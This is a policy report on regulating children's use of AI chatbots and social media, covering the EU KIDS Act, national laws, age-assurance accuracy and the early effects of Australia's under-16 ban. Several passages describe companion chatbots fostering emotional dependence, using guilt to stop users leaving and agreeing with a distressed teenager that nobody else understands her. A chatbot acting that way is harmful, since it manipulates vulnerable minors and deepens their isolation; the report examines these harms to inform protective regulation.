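The DSA clearly covers social media, and the problem there is enforcement. Early in 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay and other features broke the law. In April it made a similar finding against Meta for doing too little about children under 13 on Instagram and Facebook. A preliminary finding carries no fine, and the company can contest it. Galissaire's late-September review of the record lists no final decision in either case, almost three years after the duty began.

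### Two European proposals

The EU KIDS Act, which the European Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, would fill much of the gap on chatbots. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on it. The *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* focuses on age limits for social media, but Article 14 deals with AI.

Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains that companies would have to avoid designs that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". They would also have to assess the risks before release, and all but small firms would have to monitor them afterwards. The duties cover general-purpose chatbots as well as companions, so a company could not avoid them by calling its product an assistant. A social network or game could not switch on an embedded chatbot automatically or encourage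 minors to use it.

Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, as saying that chatbots could no longer act as human friends to minors. The proposal is narrower than that, because it would still allow a chatbot to comfort a lonely teenager if its design was not likely to make her dependent on it.

It is hard to tell when attachment becomes dependence. Roeingh imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises to always be there. A regulator who read these messages one at a time might find nothing obviously harmful, and a short test before release could miss the effect of hearing them every night for months. Training is partly what makes chatbots so agreeable, and Roeingh also points out that Article 14 does not expressly deal with it.

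The proposal relies heavily on parents of younger children. Children under 13 could use chatbots if their parents enabled and controlled access, although they generally could not have social media accounts. Galissaire (2026), in *What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act*, doubts that parents know enough about their children's AI use to control it. In a French survey in June, 40 per cent of 11- and 12-year-olds said they used general-purpose AI at least weekly, but only 26 per cent of parents thought their children did. Among AI users of that age, 14 per cent said they confided in it, but the survey covered 970 children aged 11 to 17, so this is probably a few dozen children at most. The parents' underestimate is the more useful finding, because parents who don't know that their child uses a chatbot will not set limits on it.

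The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November to deal with unfair selling and design. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would bar any trader from running an online interface that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The DSA has a similar rule, but it covers only online platforms and has large exceptions. The new rule would probably cover companion apps that use guilt to keep people from leaving.

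Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Digital Fairness Act* that the proposal would also let users turn off addictive features and ban loot boxes for minors. The European Parliament had already called for the loot box ban in *New EU measures needed to make online services safer for minors*.

Other protections for minors in the proposal are weaker than they look. It would bar traders from using profiling to target advertisements at minors and from charging them personalised prices likely to harm them, but both only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that the customer is a minor. Traders need not collect extra data to find out, so a company could benefit from not knowing its customers' ages, unless another law required it to check.

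The provision most useful against future delays may be the one letting the Commission add new manipulative designs to a blacklist without a new law. The Commission could then ban a chatbot tactic that nobody foresaw in 2026 much faster than legislators could. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts arguments over how far this power may go, since the EU treaties reserve essential questions for the legislature. Even if the legislature agreed to the whole proposal quickly, the rules would not apply until 12 months after they entered into force.

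### Rules outside the EU

Britain's Online Safety Act was written mainly for social networks and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, said in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with each other on the service, if it searches several websites, or if it can produce pornography. A chatbot that only talks privately with one person can fall outside the Act. In February 2026 the government promised to bring all chatbots under the duties on illegal content. Those duties would cover encouraging suicide, which is a crime in Britain, but not bad but legal advice, such as agreeing with a girl that all her friends hate her.

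Australia's rules cover more chatbots. Since March 2026, its online safety codes have required AI services, including companion chatbots and general assistants, to protect minors from pornography and from material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating. Industry bodies draft the codes, which become enforceable when the online safety regulator registers them. Penalties run up to A$49.5 million. The regulator can also reject a code and write its own standard, which gives companies a reason to draft serious codes.

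The US Congress has not passed a law specifically on chatbots and children, but some states have acted. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. California defines a companion chatbot as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. ChatGPT arguably does both, but OpenAI could dispute this in court.

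American campaigners disagree about whether such laws should cover general-purpose chatbots. The model bill in the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The SAFE CHAT Act Summary* (2025) covers only companion chatbots, while the Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026) covers any conversational AI offered to the general public. The broader definition is better for this purpose. Adam Raine's parents are suing over ChatGPT, and a law limited to companions might not have applied to it because OpenAI sells it as an assistant.

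Several federal bills would go further than the state laws. The Office of Senator Curtis' *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) describes a bill from June that would ban chatbots from encouraging self-harm, prohibit advertising to children through chatbots, and require annual independent audits. That bill has made little progress, as the text in the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) is for referral to a committee. Another Senate bill, S. 4199, includes a warning that companies could put advertisements into replies, where children would struggle to recognise them.

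Brazil's Digital Statute of the Child and Adolescent, in force since March 2026, instead covers digital products that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use, so legislators don't have to name chatbots or whatever replaces them. But a company may not know what a broadly worded duty requires of its product until the data protection authority, which enforces the statute, tells it.

China has perhaps the most detailed rules on human-like AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a draft in December 2025, and the final measures took effect in July 2026. The draft covered AI that imitates human personality and interacts emotionally with users, and required a guardian's consent before a minor could use it for emotional companionship. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI require content to uphold "core socialist values", so the country's AI rules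 protect the state's version of the truth as well as children.

### A 14-year-old who confides in a chatbot

If a 14-year-old tells a general-purpose chatbot every night for a month that she feels worthless and has nobody else to talk to, and then writes that she wants to die, the chatbot company's duties depend on where she lives.

| Where she lives | What the company owes her | Main shortfall |
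|---|---|---|
| EU | Tell her that it is an AI; avoid manipulation likely to cause significant harm | No specific duty to respond to her distress |
| UK | If the chatbot counts as a search service, protect her from content that encourages suicide or self-harm | A private chat without search can fall outside the law |
| California and New York | Refer her to crisis services when she mentions suicide; remind her every three hours that it is not human (in California, if the company knows she is a minor) | Little help during the month before; the company may deny that its product is a companion |
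| Brazil | Design the service to reduce the risk of content that encourages self-harm; offer tools for parents | Unclear what this requires in a conversation |
| Australia | Keep her from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating | Covers harmful material, not dependence |
| China | Under the 2025 draft, have a person take over and contact her guardian | An assistant may fall outside if it does not offer emotional interaction |

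Most of these duties matter only on the last night, or if the chatbot says something plainly dangerous. During the month before, the chatbot could agree with her that nobody else understands her and still comply with most of these laws. The KIDS Act would come closest to covering that month, because it would apply to the design of the relationship as well as to particular messages.

A school counsellor who heard the same things would usually have a professional duty to act, and in many places would have to tell someone. Under the SAFE KIDS Act, companies would have to notify parents when a child faces an imminent risk of serious harm. That could save the life of a child whose parents don't know how ill she is. But she may stop confiding in the chatbot if she knows the company will tell them, and if a parent is abusing her, the message could put her in more danger. China's draft has the same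 weakness. It would be safer to require companies to involve a trained person, who could then decide whether to call her parents, but this would cost them much more.

It is also hard to decide how much a chatbot should remember about a minor. The KIDS Act would bar chatbots from using, by default, what a minor said in earlier conversations, because memory can deepen dependence and accumulates sensitive information. Roeingh points out that a chatbot with no memory of a user's suicidal thoughts from the night before would also miss a warning sign, so the proposal makes an exception for safety. To use that exception, the company must decide which remarks matter for the minor's safety. "I want to die" is easy to classify, but a month of remarks about feeling worthless may look important only afterwards.

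### Whether enforced rules reduce harm

The laws on chatbots are too new for anyone to know whether they make children safer. Starting in July 2027, California will require chatbot companies to report how often they referred users to crisis services. These figures will show whether companies are following the law, but not whether teenagers called those services or felt better afterwards.

An older rule gives some reason for caution. In 2019 China limited minors to 90 minutes of online games on most days. Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined more than seven billion hours of playtime from Chinese accounts and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common after the limit. They could not separate children's accounts from adults', so the limit may have reduced children's play without showing up in the total. But a government should have better evidence than this before telling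 parents it has solved the problem.

Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s may have a similar problem. LaCasse reports in *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* that teenagers have found fairly easy ways around it.

Before a new rule takes effect, regulators could collect data to compare with later results. For example, they could ask companies for anonymous figures on how many minors have long late-night conversations. Without such a baseline, it will be hard to tell whether the rule works.

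### What exists internationally

In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed to prioritising national policies and standards on child safety online by 2030. The Compact is not a treaty and has no penalties. A government could do nothing until 2029 without missing the deadline, but a child who was 14 in 2024 would be an adult by then.

The Compact also led to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in Geneva in July. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) describes the Dialogue as a recurring forum in which governments and others share experience and build common approaches. The forum lets poorer countries take part as equals in discussions that countries with large AI industries have dominated. But it does not draft treaties and cannot give orders to companies or governments.

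The consultations before the first meeting showed how hard agreement may be. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments put building their countries' capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Both priorities are reasonable, and safety rules depend partly on capacity, since a country without engineers or a working regulator would struggle to enforce a rule on chatbots. ITU's announcement of the meeting does not mention children, but Guterres used his opening speech to call for shared standards to keep them safe when they use AI, according to L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026).

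AI companies made three sets of promises in the autumn of 2026, none of which appears to include a commitment specifically about children:

- At the White House in September, companies signed what Euronews' *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development* (2026) describes as a morally binding accord. The government has since set deadlines for commitments such as internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators.
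- In Paris on 9 November, ten companies and six countries signed a declaration on the safety of advanced AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports promises of shutdown mechanisms and outside testing, but no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
- In Britain in early December, companies including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports ten principles, including that AI should be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control.

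The promises are mainly about advanced AI causing large-scale harm or escaping control. This is a serious danger to children as well as adults, but guarding against it takes different precautions from making a chatbot safe for children. A company could have a shutdown switch, an internal safety team and an outside evaluator without ever testing how its chatbot talks to a distressed 14-year-old. "Safe by design" could include such a test, but a company could also read it as not requiring one.

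Enforcement is weak too. LaCasse reports that the consequences for companies that miss the White House deadlines are unknown, and that it is unclear whether the British principles bind anyone. Companies that break public promises may lose customers' trust, and in some countries regulators can sue them for misleading consumers. A specific promise, such as a date for appointing an evaluator, is easier to sue over than a general commitment to dignity or fairness.

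### The case against new rules

One objection is that governments don't need special AI laws because existing law already applies. A company that lies about safety may break consumer law, one that sells a defective product may owe compensation, and someone who makes sexual images of children commits a crime in many countries whatever software they use. The strongest evidence for this objection is the American states' settlement with Meta, in which the states relied largely on existing consumer and privacy law and won limits on teenagers' use that no new AI law has produced.

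Courts and legislators are also adapting older law to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's product liability claim against Character.AI over her son's suicide go ahead, treating the app as a product for the purposes of that claim. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and lets people claim for medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026.

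Existing law is therefore stronger than the phrase "unregulated AI" suggests, but its main weakness is that it usually works after someone has been hurt. The states sued Meta in October 2023, almost three years before the settlement, and Character.AI settled the Florida case before a jury could decide what a safe chatbot must do. Liability also works badly against a small company that cannot pay. With a specific rule, such as a duty to respond properly to suicidal messages, every company knows its obligations before a child dies. It is better to have both liability and specific rules, since lawsuits can reveal harms that legislators didn't foresee.

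Another objection is that early rules can make mistakes permanent. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to change when it is new, but that by the time people understand its harms, it has become hard to change. The department's warning about a closing window rests on how easy new technology is to change, while its critics point to how little is known about the harms. Both are right about chatbots, because companies are still choosing their business models and researchers don't yet know which features make children dependent.

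In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed a bill to stop companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably harm them. He feared that it was broad enough to keep minors from using such products at all. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues more generally that the AI Act over-regulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. In her view, the 2026 amendments mostly allowed more time without fixing this.

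Postponing rules because nobody has written the standards is a poor way to regulate, but the delay is an argument for rules that companies can follow without hundreds of pages of standards. Legislators can act first where the harm is clear and there are few good uses, as with software that digitally undresses children in photos. They could start on emotional dependence by requiring companies to measure and report it, then set limits once they know more. They can also set a date for reviewing each rule, so that mistakes don't last because nobody gets round to correcting them.

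New rules may also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found that shortly after the EU's data protection law took effect, websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers. The market became 17 per cent more concentrated, and Google and Facebook gained relative to their rivals. OpenAI's *A European youth safety blueprint for AI chatbots* asks European policymakers to require policies for under-18s, safeguards against manipulation and common standards for parental controls. The requests are sensible, but meeting them would cost OpenAI less than it would cost a new competitor, because OpenAI has already built many of these protections.

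Exempting small companies from chatbot rules could be a serious mistake, even though it is the usual answer and the EU exempts them from the DSA's duty to protect minors. Companion chatbots handled simulated health crises much worse than general assistants did, and some companion apps come from small companies, so an exemption based on size could leave out some of the most dangerous products. Governments would do better to require the same basic protections from every company and give small ones free test conversations and clear instructions.

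Overlap between laws is also a problem. The technology lobby CCIA told Reuters that the KIDS Act would create duplication that ultimately weakens protection for children, as LaCasse reports. Galissaire likewise warns, in a review of the EU's digital rules, that the same feature could fall under the DSA, the AI Act, the KIDS Act and consumer law. Several regulators might then be responsible for an autoplay button, each waiting for another to act. The Commission could reduce this risk by naming one regulator to lead each case. Overlap is a poor argument against the chatbot rules, though, because existing laws don't cover most of a child's conversations with a chatbot.

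Some governments reject global regulation of AI. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Many of the largest AI companies are American, so a binding global agreement would be far less effective without the United States.

But a government can oppose global regulation and still accept rules for children. In December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft a national law to override state AI laws, but told them to leave state child safety protections alone. Rules can also spread without a treaty. If the EU, Brazil and Australia require the same protections, a company may find it cheaper to build them into one product for everyone than to maintain a less safe version for other countries. Companies don't always do this, however,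 and countries with small markets and weak regulators are the least able to demand the same protections for their children.

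## Age limits and age checks

According to CADE, the department cautions that age restrictions and age verification alone are unlikely to protect children adequately. A government could accept this and still set a minimum age, provided it also took other measures. UNRIC attributes the caution to child rights experts and adds social interaction to the possible losses of privacy, education and support.

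In debates about age limits, people often confuse minimum ages, age assurance and age-appropriate settings. A minimum age is a rule about who may use a service. Age assurance is how the service finds out who is old enough. Age-appropriate settings change how the service works for the children it lets in, for example by silencing notifications at night.

A service can set a minimum age without checking ages, or have settings for minors without excluding them. For years most large platforms had a minimum age of 13 and did little more than ask for a date of birth. Under the Meta settlement, a 17-year-old can still use Instagram but gets a different version. Settings for minors still depend on age assurance, because a company that can't tell which users are 14 can protect them only by giving everyone the protective version.

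### How a service works out someone's age

For a document check, the user photographs a passport or driving licence. Software reads the date of birth and usually compares the document's photo with a selfie. This is the most accurate method when the document is genuine and belongs to the user. It fails when a child borrows an older sister's licence and the service doesn't compare faces, and it shuts out people without documents. It also requires the most sensitive data, since the company or its contractor learns who the user is.

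Facial age estimation needs only a selfie. Developers train a model on photographs of people whose ages they know, and the model then estimates the age of a new face. The service compares that estimate with a threshold. The company doesn't need a name and can delete the picture afterwards. The method makes mistakes because some 14-year-olds look 17 and some 20-year-olds look 15, and because developers have too few photographs of some groups. The *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, focused on facial estimation because the evidence of such gaps was clearest there. A spokesperson for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, said the tools needed retraining for ages 13 to 15 and for the country's range of ethnicities, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data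 analysis*.

Age inference works out a person's likely age from records and behaviour. Australia's government-funded Age Assurance Technology Trial lists electoral enrolment, school year, past transactions, email metadata and patterns of device use as possible evidence. An email address that someone has used for 15 years, for example, probably belongs to an adult. Inference helps people without documents, and the user doesn't have to do anything. But it can go wrong when a family shares a tablet, and the company may have to watch people for some time before it can guess their age.

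### What the error rates mean for 1,000 users

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age estimation on people of known age. One of the best algorithms it tested in 2024 came from the British company Yoti. It placed 57 per cent of 13- to 16-year-olds in the correct age band, and wrongly placed 8.3 per cent of 8- to 12-year-olds in it, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. If a chat service for ages 13 to 16 relied on that algorithm, it would turn away 430 of every 1,000 teenagers of the right age and admit 83 of every 1,000 children aged 8 to 12 who tried to join.

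A service with a single age limit can require an estimated age somewhat above it, which lets fewer underage users through but wrongly blocks more users who are old enough. In its own later tests, Yoti correctly judged 99.3 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 21, and its average error for people aged 18 to 24 was 2.1 years, as Biometric Update's *Yoti shows further facial age estimation accuracy gains ahead of OSA deadline* reports. The table applies these figures to a site with a legal limit of 18.

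| Estimated age needed to pass | Of 1,000 users aged 13 to 17, how many pass | Of 1,000 users aged 18 to 24, how many the site blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | about 140 | about 150 |
| 21 | 7 | about 440 |

Only the 7 comes directly from Yoti's tests. The other numbers are calculated by assuming that users are spread evenly across the ages and that errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age. For adults, an average error of 2.1 years gives a standard deviation of about 2.6 years. For children, the calculation uses about 1.8 years, the standard deviation that reproduces the 7. The three-year margin keeps out nearly all the children, but the site has to ask almost half of the young adults for other proof of age.

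Independent results are less favourable. In NIST's tests, the best algorithm in May 2026 passed 17 in every 1,000 under-age people at a threshold of 25, with a margin of error of 10 either way, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That was an improvement on the first round in 2024, when the best algorithm passed 47 in 1,000 and the worst 353, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*.

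A limit of 16 is harder to apply than a limit of 18. According to Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation*, the Australian trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of the limit, so some 13- and 14-year-olds will pass as 16. A three-year margin would stop most of them, but it would also block most 16- and 17-year-olds, who are less likely than adults to have a driving licence to prove their age.

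Age checks wrongly pass many more under-16s if people can retry. The regulator eSafety found in a March compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026), that some platforms let under-16s repeat the same check until they got a result of 16 or over. Suppose a 14-year-old has a 10 per cent chance of passing each time. If the attempts were independent, she would have a 41 per cent chance of passing at least once in five tries, and 65 per cent in ten. The real odds are lower because the same face tends to produce similar errors, though she may be able to raise them by changing the lighting or putting on make-up.

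### What happened in Australia

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain platforms to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. eSafety considers that the law covers ten platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Kick, Reddit, Snapchat, Threads, TikTok, Twitch, X and YouTube. The law does not penalise children or parents. It also does not stop a child from watching YouTube without logging in, so "ban" is a slightly misleading name for it.

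Platforms restricted about 4.7 million accounts in the first half of December, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*. The Australian Government's *Tech giants warned step social media laws or face significant fines* gives a total of 5 million by early March. Australia has only about two million children aged 10 to 15, so many of the accounts must have been duplicates or no longer in use.

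Surveys of children give a better idea of the effect. eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026) surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 just before the law took effect and again in March and April. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent. The share who had used one in the past four weeks, with or without an account, fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Children reported using social media about as often as before.

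Most of those who kept their accounts hardly had to evade anything. Half said a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age, and 37 per cent had an account that listed them as 16 or older. Another 18 per cent said an age check had got their age wrong, while 11 per cent had help from a parent and 7 per cent used a VPN, which hides a user's location. (They could give more than one reason.)

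An independent study, *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It followed 408 adolescents and found that more than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months. Between 15 and 19 per cent of under-16s, depending on age group, had used a fake account.

Barnes and colleagues also compared teenagers just under 16 with those just over 16, who should be alike except that the law applies only to the younger group. They found no significant difference in daily use. But only 87 teenagers were close enough to 16 to compare, and the result was compatible with anything from a huge fall to a huge rise in use, so it is not evidence that the law failed.

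The same study's simpler figures are more encouraging for the law's supporters. Daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds but rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group would otherwise have followed the older one, the law cut their daily use by about 17 percentage points (the percentages given are rounded). That is a big assumption with groups this small, and daily use barely changed among 12- and 13-year-olds.

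#### Where children went instead

Some online activity moved to other services. eSafety found that the share of children using messaging platforms at least daily rose from 40.5 to 52.3 per cent, and the share playing online games every day rose from 26.4 to 29 per cent. Pinterest, which was not on the regulator's list of restricted platforms, also gained young users. Use of Reddit, which is on the list, rose too, so some of these changes may be ordinary shifts in popularity.

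So far there is no sign of one obvious worry, that children who lose Instagram will turn to a chatbot for company. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used AI chatbots, assistants or companions. In the study by Barnes and colleagues, 23 to 40 per cent of participants, depending on age group, thought they were spending less time with AI companions, while 8 to 12 per cent thought they were spending more. But most children still had social media, so neither result shows what they would do if they lost it.

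Among children who had used social media in the past four weeks, the share whose parents were unaware of it rose from 23 to 33 per cent. Some parents may have assumed that the law had dealt with the problem, and some children may have become more secretive. A child who is not supposed to be on a platform may also hesitate to tell an adult when something goes wrong there.

#### Wellbeing

Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, and 65 per cent said the restrictions had not affected them at all. A small proportion felt less connected to friends, and others felt safer or under less pressure.

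This is almost no evidence about whether social media harms children, because only 13 per cent of those surveyed had gone from having an account to having none. If losing an account improved a child's wellbeing by 0.06 standard deviations, as giving up Facebook did for adults in the largest experiment, the average across all the children surveyed would rise by less than 0.01. A survey of 803 could not detect that change. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said it was too early to conclude that the policy had failed. eSafety was due to collect its 12-month data in November and December 2026.

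#### Enforcement

The regulator blames the platforms for the weak results, and its survey largely supports this. But to win a case, it must show that a platform lacked appropriate systems and processes, according to eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*. Proving that some children still have accounts is not enough. *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the government introduced a bill to double the maximum fine to A$99 million and let the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails. By October, Australia was preparing to sue Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube, according to *Social media ban* (Stanciuc, 2026).

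British experience with pornography suggests that stricter checks can change behaviour. The ten most popular pornography sites in Britain now all check ages, and Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* finds that the checks appear to deter some children. Barnes and colleagues cite falls of 30 to 50 per cent in access to such sites. They also note that some VPN subscriptions rose more than tenfold, so part of the fall may come from people hiding their location. Children probably also have much stronger reasons to get back onto a platform where their friends are than to get back onto a pornography site.

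### Other countries and AI chatbots

Other governments are pursuing age limits without waiting for Australia's results. In June 2026 Britain announced plans to stop social media platforms from serving under-16s. France's National Assembly has passed a bill setting a limit of 15, and Denmark, Malaysia, Poland, Slovenia and Spain are considering limits. Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026) adds Greece, Norway and Türkiye to the countries advancing similar laws. Indonesia already has a ban in force, according to eMarketer's *70% of Australian minors still use social media*.

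These measures mainly cover social media. None of the ten platforms on Australia's list is a chatbot, so a 13-year-old who can't have an Instagram account can still use a chatbot, subject to the content rules in Australia's separate safety codes. The EU's proposed KIDS Act would go further by requiring parents to enable and control chatbots for children under 13. In the United States, the GUARD Act, a Senate bill from October 2025, would ban AI companions for anyone under 18, but Congress has not passed it.

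Keeping children off social media while leaving them free to form attachments to chatbots is odd, though legislators have had much longer to study social media. *Getting children's safety online right* (2025), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), recommends the better approach of aiming restrictions at clearly identified harms, as governments already do with pornography and gambling. It says chatbots and addictive features may also warrant age restrictions or design changes. A government could then bar children from romantic role play with a chatbot but still let them use one for homework help.

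### Age prediction by AI companies

AI companies have started to estimate users' ages without waiting for such laws. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. OpenAI began using age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. Its system infers whether an account probably belongs to a minor from evidence such as the user's stated age, the account's age and its usual hours of activity. If so, ChatGPT limits material such as sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. Adults mistaken for minors can restore full access by proving their age, for example with a selfie.

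Even a fairly accurate age-check system will misclassify many adults, because adults greatly outnumber children on most services. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the system flags 90 per cent of the minors but also 10 per cent of the adults. It will flag 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the users it treats as children will be adults. The other 10 minors will get the adult version.

Those ten matter most, and they may not be typical. A system that uses the time of day to predict age may be more likely to classify a distressed 14-year-old as an adult if the child writes to a chatbot at two in the morning. Age prediction is still well suited to choosing settings, because a mistake usually annoys an adult but doesn't take away their account. It would be unwise to make a chatbot's response to suicidal messages depend on age prediction.

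### School bans on generative AI

Schools know their pupils' ages, so they can restrict AI without having to guess them. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (September 2026). New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students.

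Schools are mainly trying to protect learning, and the evidence gives them some reason to. But in the Turkish experiment, the ordinary chatbot lowered exam scores while the one that gave hints did not, and a ban on all generative AI would remove both. A ban in school also does little about homework, where many children use chatbots. A moratorium makes sense mainly if the district uses the time to test which products help.

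### The argument for a minimum age

Supporters of age limits argue that harm depends on age, that companies will not protect children unless governments force them to, and that parents cannot solve the problem alone.

Some evidence suggests that age matters. *Delaying children's first use of social media may protect mental health* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Australian research linking later first use to better mental health, though parents who delay social media may differ in other ways. In Orben and colleagues' (2022) analysis of data on 17,409 British people aged 10 to 21, higher use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later at ages 11 to 13 for girls, 14 to 15 for boys, and 19 for both. This supports the idea of sensitive periods but gives no particular reason to set the age limit at 16. *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues,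 2026) notes that reviews have found only small associations between social media use and adolescents' mental health.

The evidence about companies is stronger. eSafety (2025) examined eight services and found that many relied on children to give their true age at sign-up. When the law required it, the same platforms found millions of under-age accounts within days. This supports requiring companies to act, but the requirement could as easily be safer design as an age limit. eSafety argues that a limit helps bring about safer design, since the aim includes keeping harmful features away from children "until those services are safer by design". For that to work, companies need a realistic prospect of regaining younger users once they have made the changes.

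The argument about parents has the best support from Australia. A mother who keeps her daughter off Snapchat when the rest of the class has it may leave her without a social life, so many parents give in to a situation that few of them wanted. A common rule can change that, and early signs suggest it has. The share of parents who felt pressure to conform to what other parents allowed fell from 22.6 to 17.3 per cent, and the share of children who thought those without social media were missing out fell from 43 to 36 per cent. In *Age restrictions alone won't keep children safe online* (2025), UNICEF warns that bans carry risks of their own but agrees that the status quo is failing children, and says parents currently have to "police algorithms they can't see".

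#### Privacy and access

To identify children, a platform has to check adults too. The Internet Society's *Age Restrictions and Online Safety* (2025) warns that age checks without strong protections could become entry points for data breaches and cybercrime. Discord, a chat platform, disclosed such a breach in October 2025, saying hackers might have obtained pictures of identity documents that about 70,000 users had submitted to prove their age. According to Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible*, the Australian trial also found that some providers were building tools to let regulators, police or coroners retrace a person's age checks, which would mean keeping data for no good reason.

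Better engineering can resolve much of this objection. An independent service can check a document once and issue a digital token that shows a platform only that the holder is over 16. A well-designed system also keeps the issuer from learning which platforms the user visits. This doesn't help people with no documents, for whom OHCHR wants governments to provide alternatives.

The objection about access is harder to answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, told the UN human rights office in November that for millions of young people the internet is a haven from an unsafe home or community. In *EFF Submission to OHCHR Consultation on Child Rights and Safety* (2026), Collings and Greene argue that restricting their access makes their lives less safe overall, even if it makes the internet slightly safer for them. A gay 14-year-old with hostile parents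 might lose the only people he can talk to, and letting parents give permission would not help him.

This is a serious harm, but nobody has measured how many children it affects. Australia's law reduces it by exempting messaging and logged-out viewing, although neither replaces a support group that requires an account. The current surveys are too small to settle the matter. eSafety plans to examine groups such as LGBTIQ+ children and children with disabilities when it has larger samples, and those results will test the EFF's argument much better than the averages so far. Australia's highest court heard legal challenges to the law in November and is considering them (McGuirk, 2026, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*).

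#### What governments reply

Volker Türk said blanket bans are not a "one-off panacea" and that states should make companies build in safety instead of shifting the burden to parents and children, according to Newswav's *UN warns social media bans alone won't keep children safe*. A government can agree with this and still set an age limit. Australia, for example, already has separate safety codes and describes its age limit as one part of its approach.

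iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* reports that the Australian government compares the limit to a minimum drinking age when critics point out that most children are still online. The comparison is fair in one respect, since teenage drinking doesn't prove that the drinking age is useless. But an online age check may keep a copy of a person's ID, which a bartender checking a licence doesn't do. Some teenagers also rely on social media to find people who understand them, and they don't depend on alcohol for that. The harm from alcohol is also much better established than the harm from social media.

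Britain's technology minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised to require "highly effective age assurance" rather than reasonable steps, according to GMX. This addresses the main weakness in Australia, where half of the children who kept accounts said that a platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. It also worsens the problems that critics worry about, because a check that is harder for a 14-year-old to pass will usually stop more 17-year-olds or collect more data about everyone.

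## Proving that an AI system is safe for children before release

Whatever age limits a government sets, many children will use AI, some with permission and some by getting round the checks. Both groups are safer if companies find out how a product treats children before they release it. That is the idea behind the AI Child Safety Pledge that Guterres proposed in Geneva in July. It has three rules for any AI that children are able to use:

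- Prove safety first. Before a company releases such a system, it should carry out child-specific safety testing, with independent oversight.
- Allow no sexual images of children. Companies should stop their AI from producing them, and must find, report and take down any that appear.
- Don't leave children to face a crisis alone. If a child seems distressed, the AI must stop and put the child in touch with a person who can help.

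Guterres addressed the rules to companies. In the speech, he set no deadline and appointed nobody to check compliance. There appears to be no public list of signatories. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Launch of the Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection* (2026), the pledge "will find its place" in the work of the coalition that governments launched the next day.

The second rule largely repeats earlier promises. In April 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced that it and nine other companies, including Google, Meta and Stability AI, had committed to measures against the sexual abuse of children through generative AI. xAI, which makes Grok, was not among them. A voluntary pledge has the same weakness, because the companies that most need it can decline to sign.

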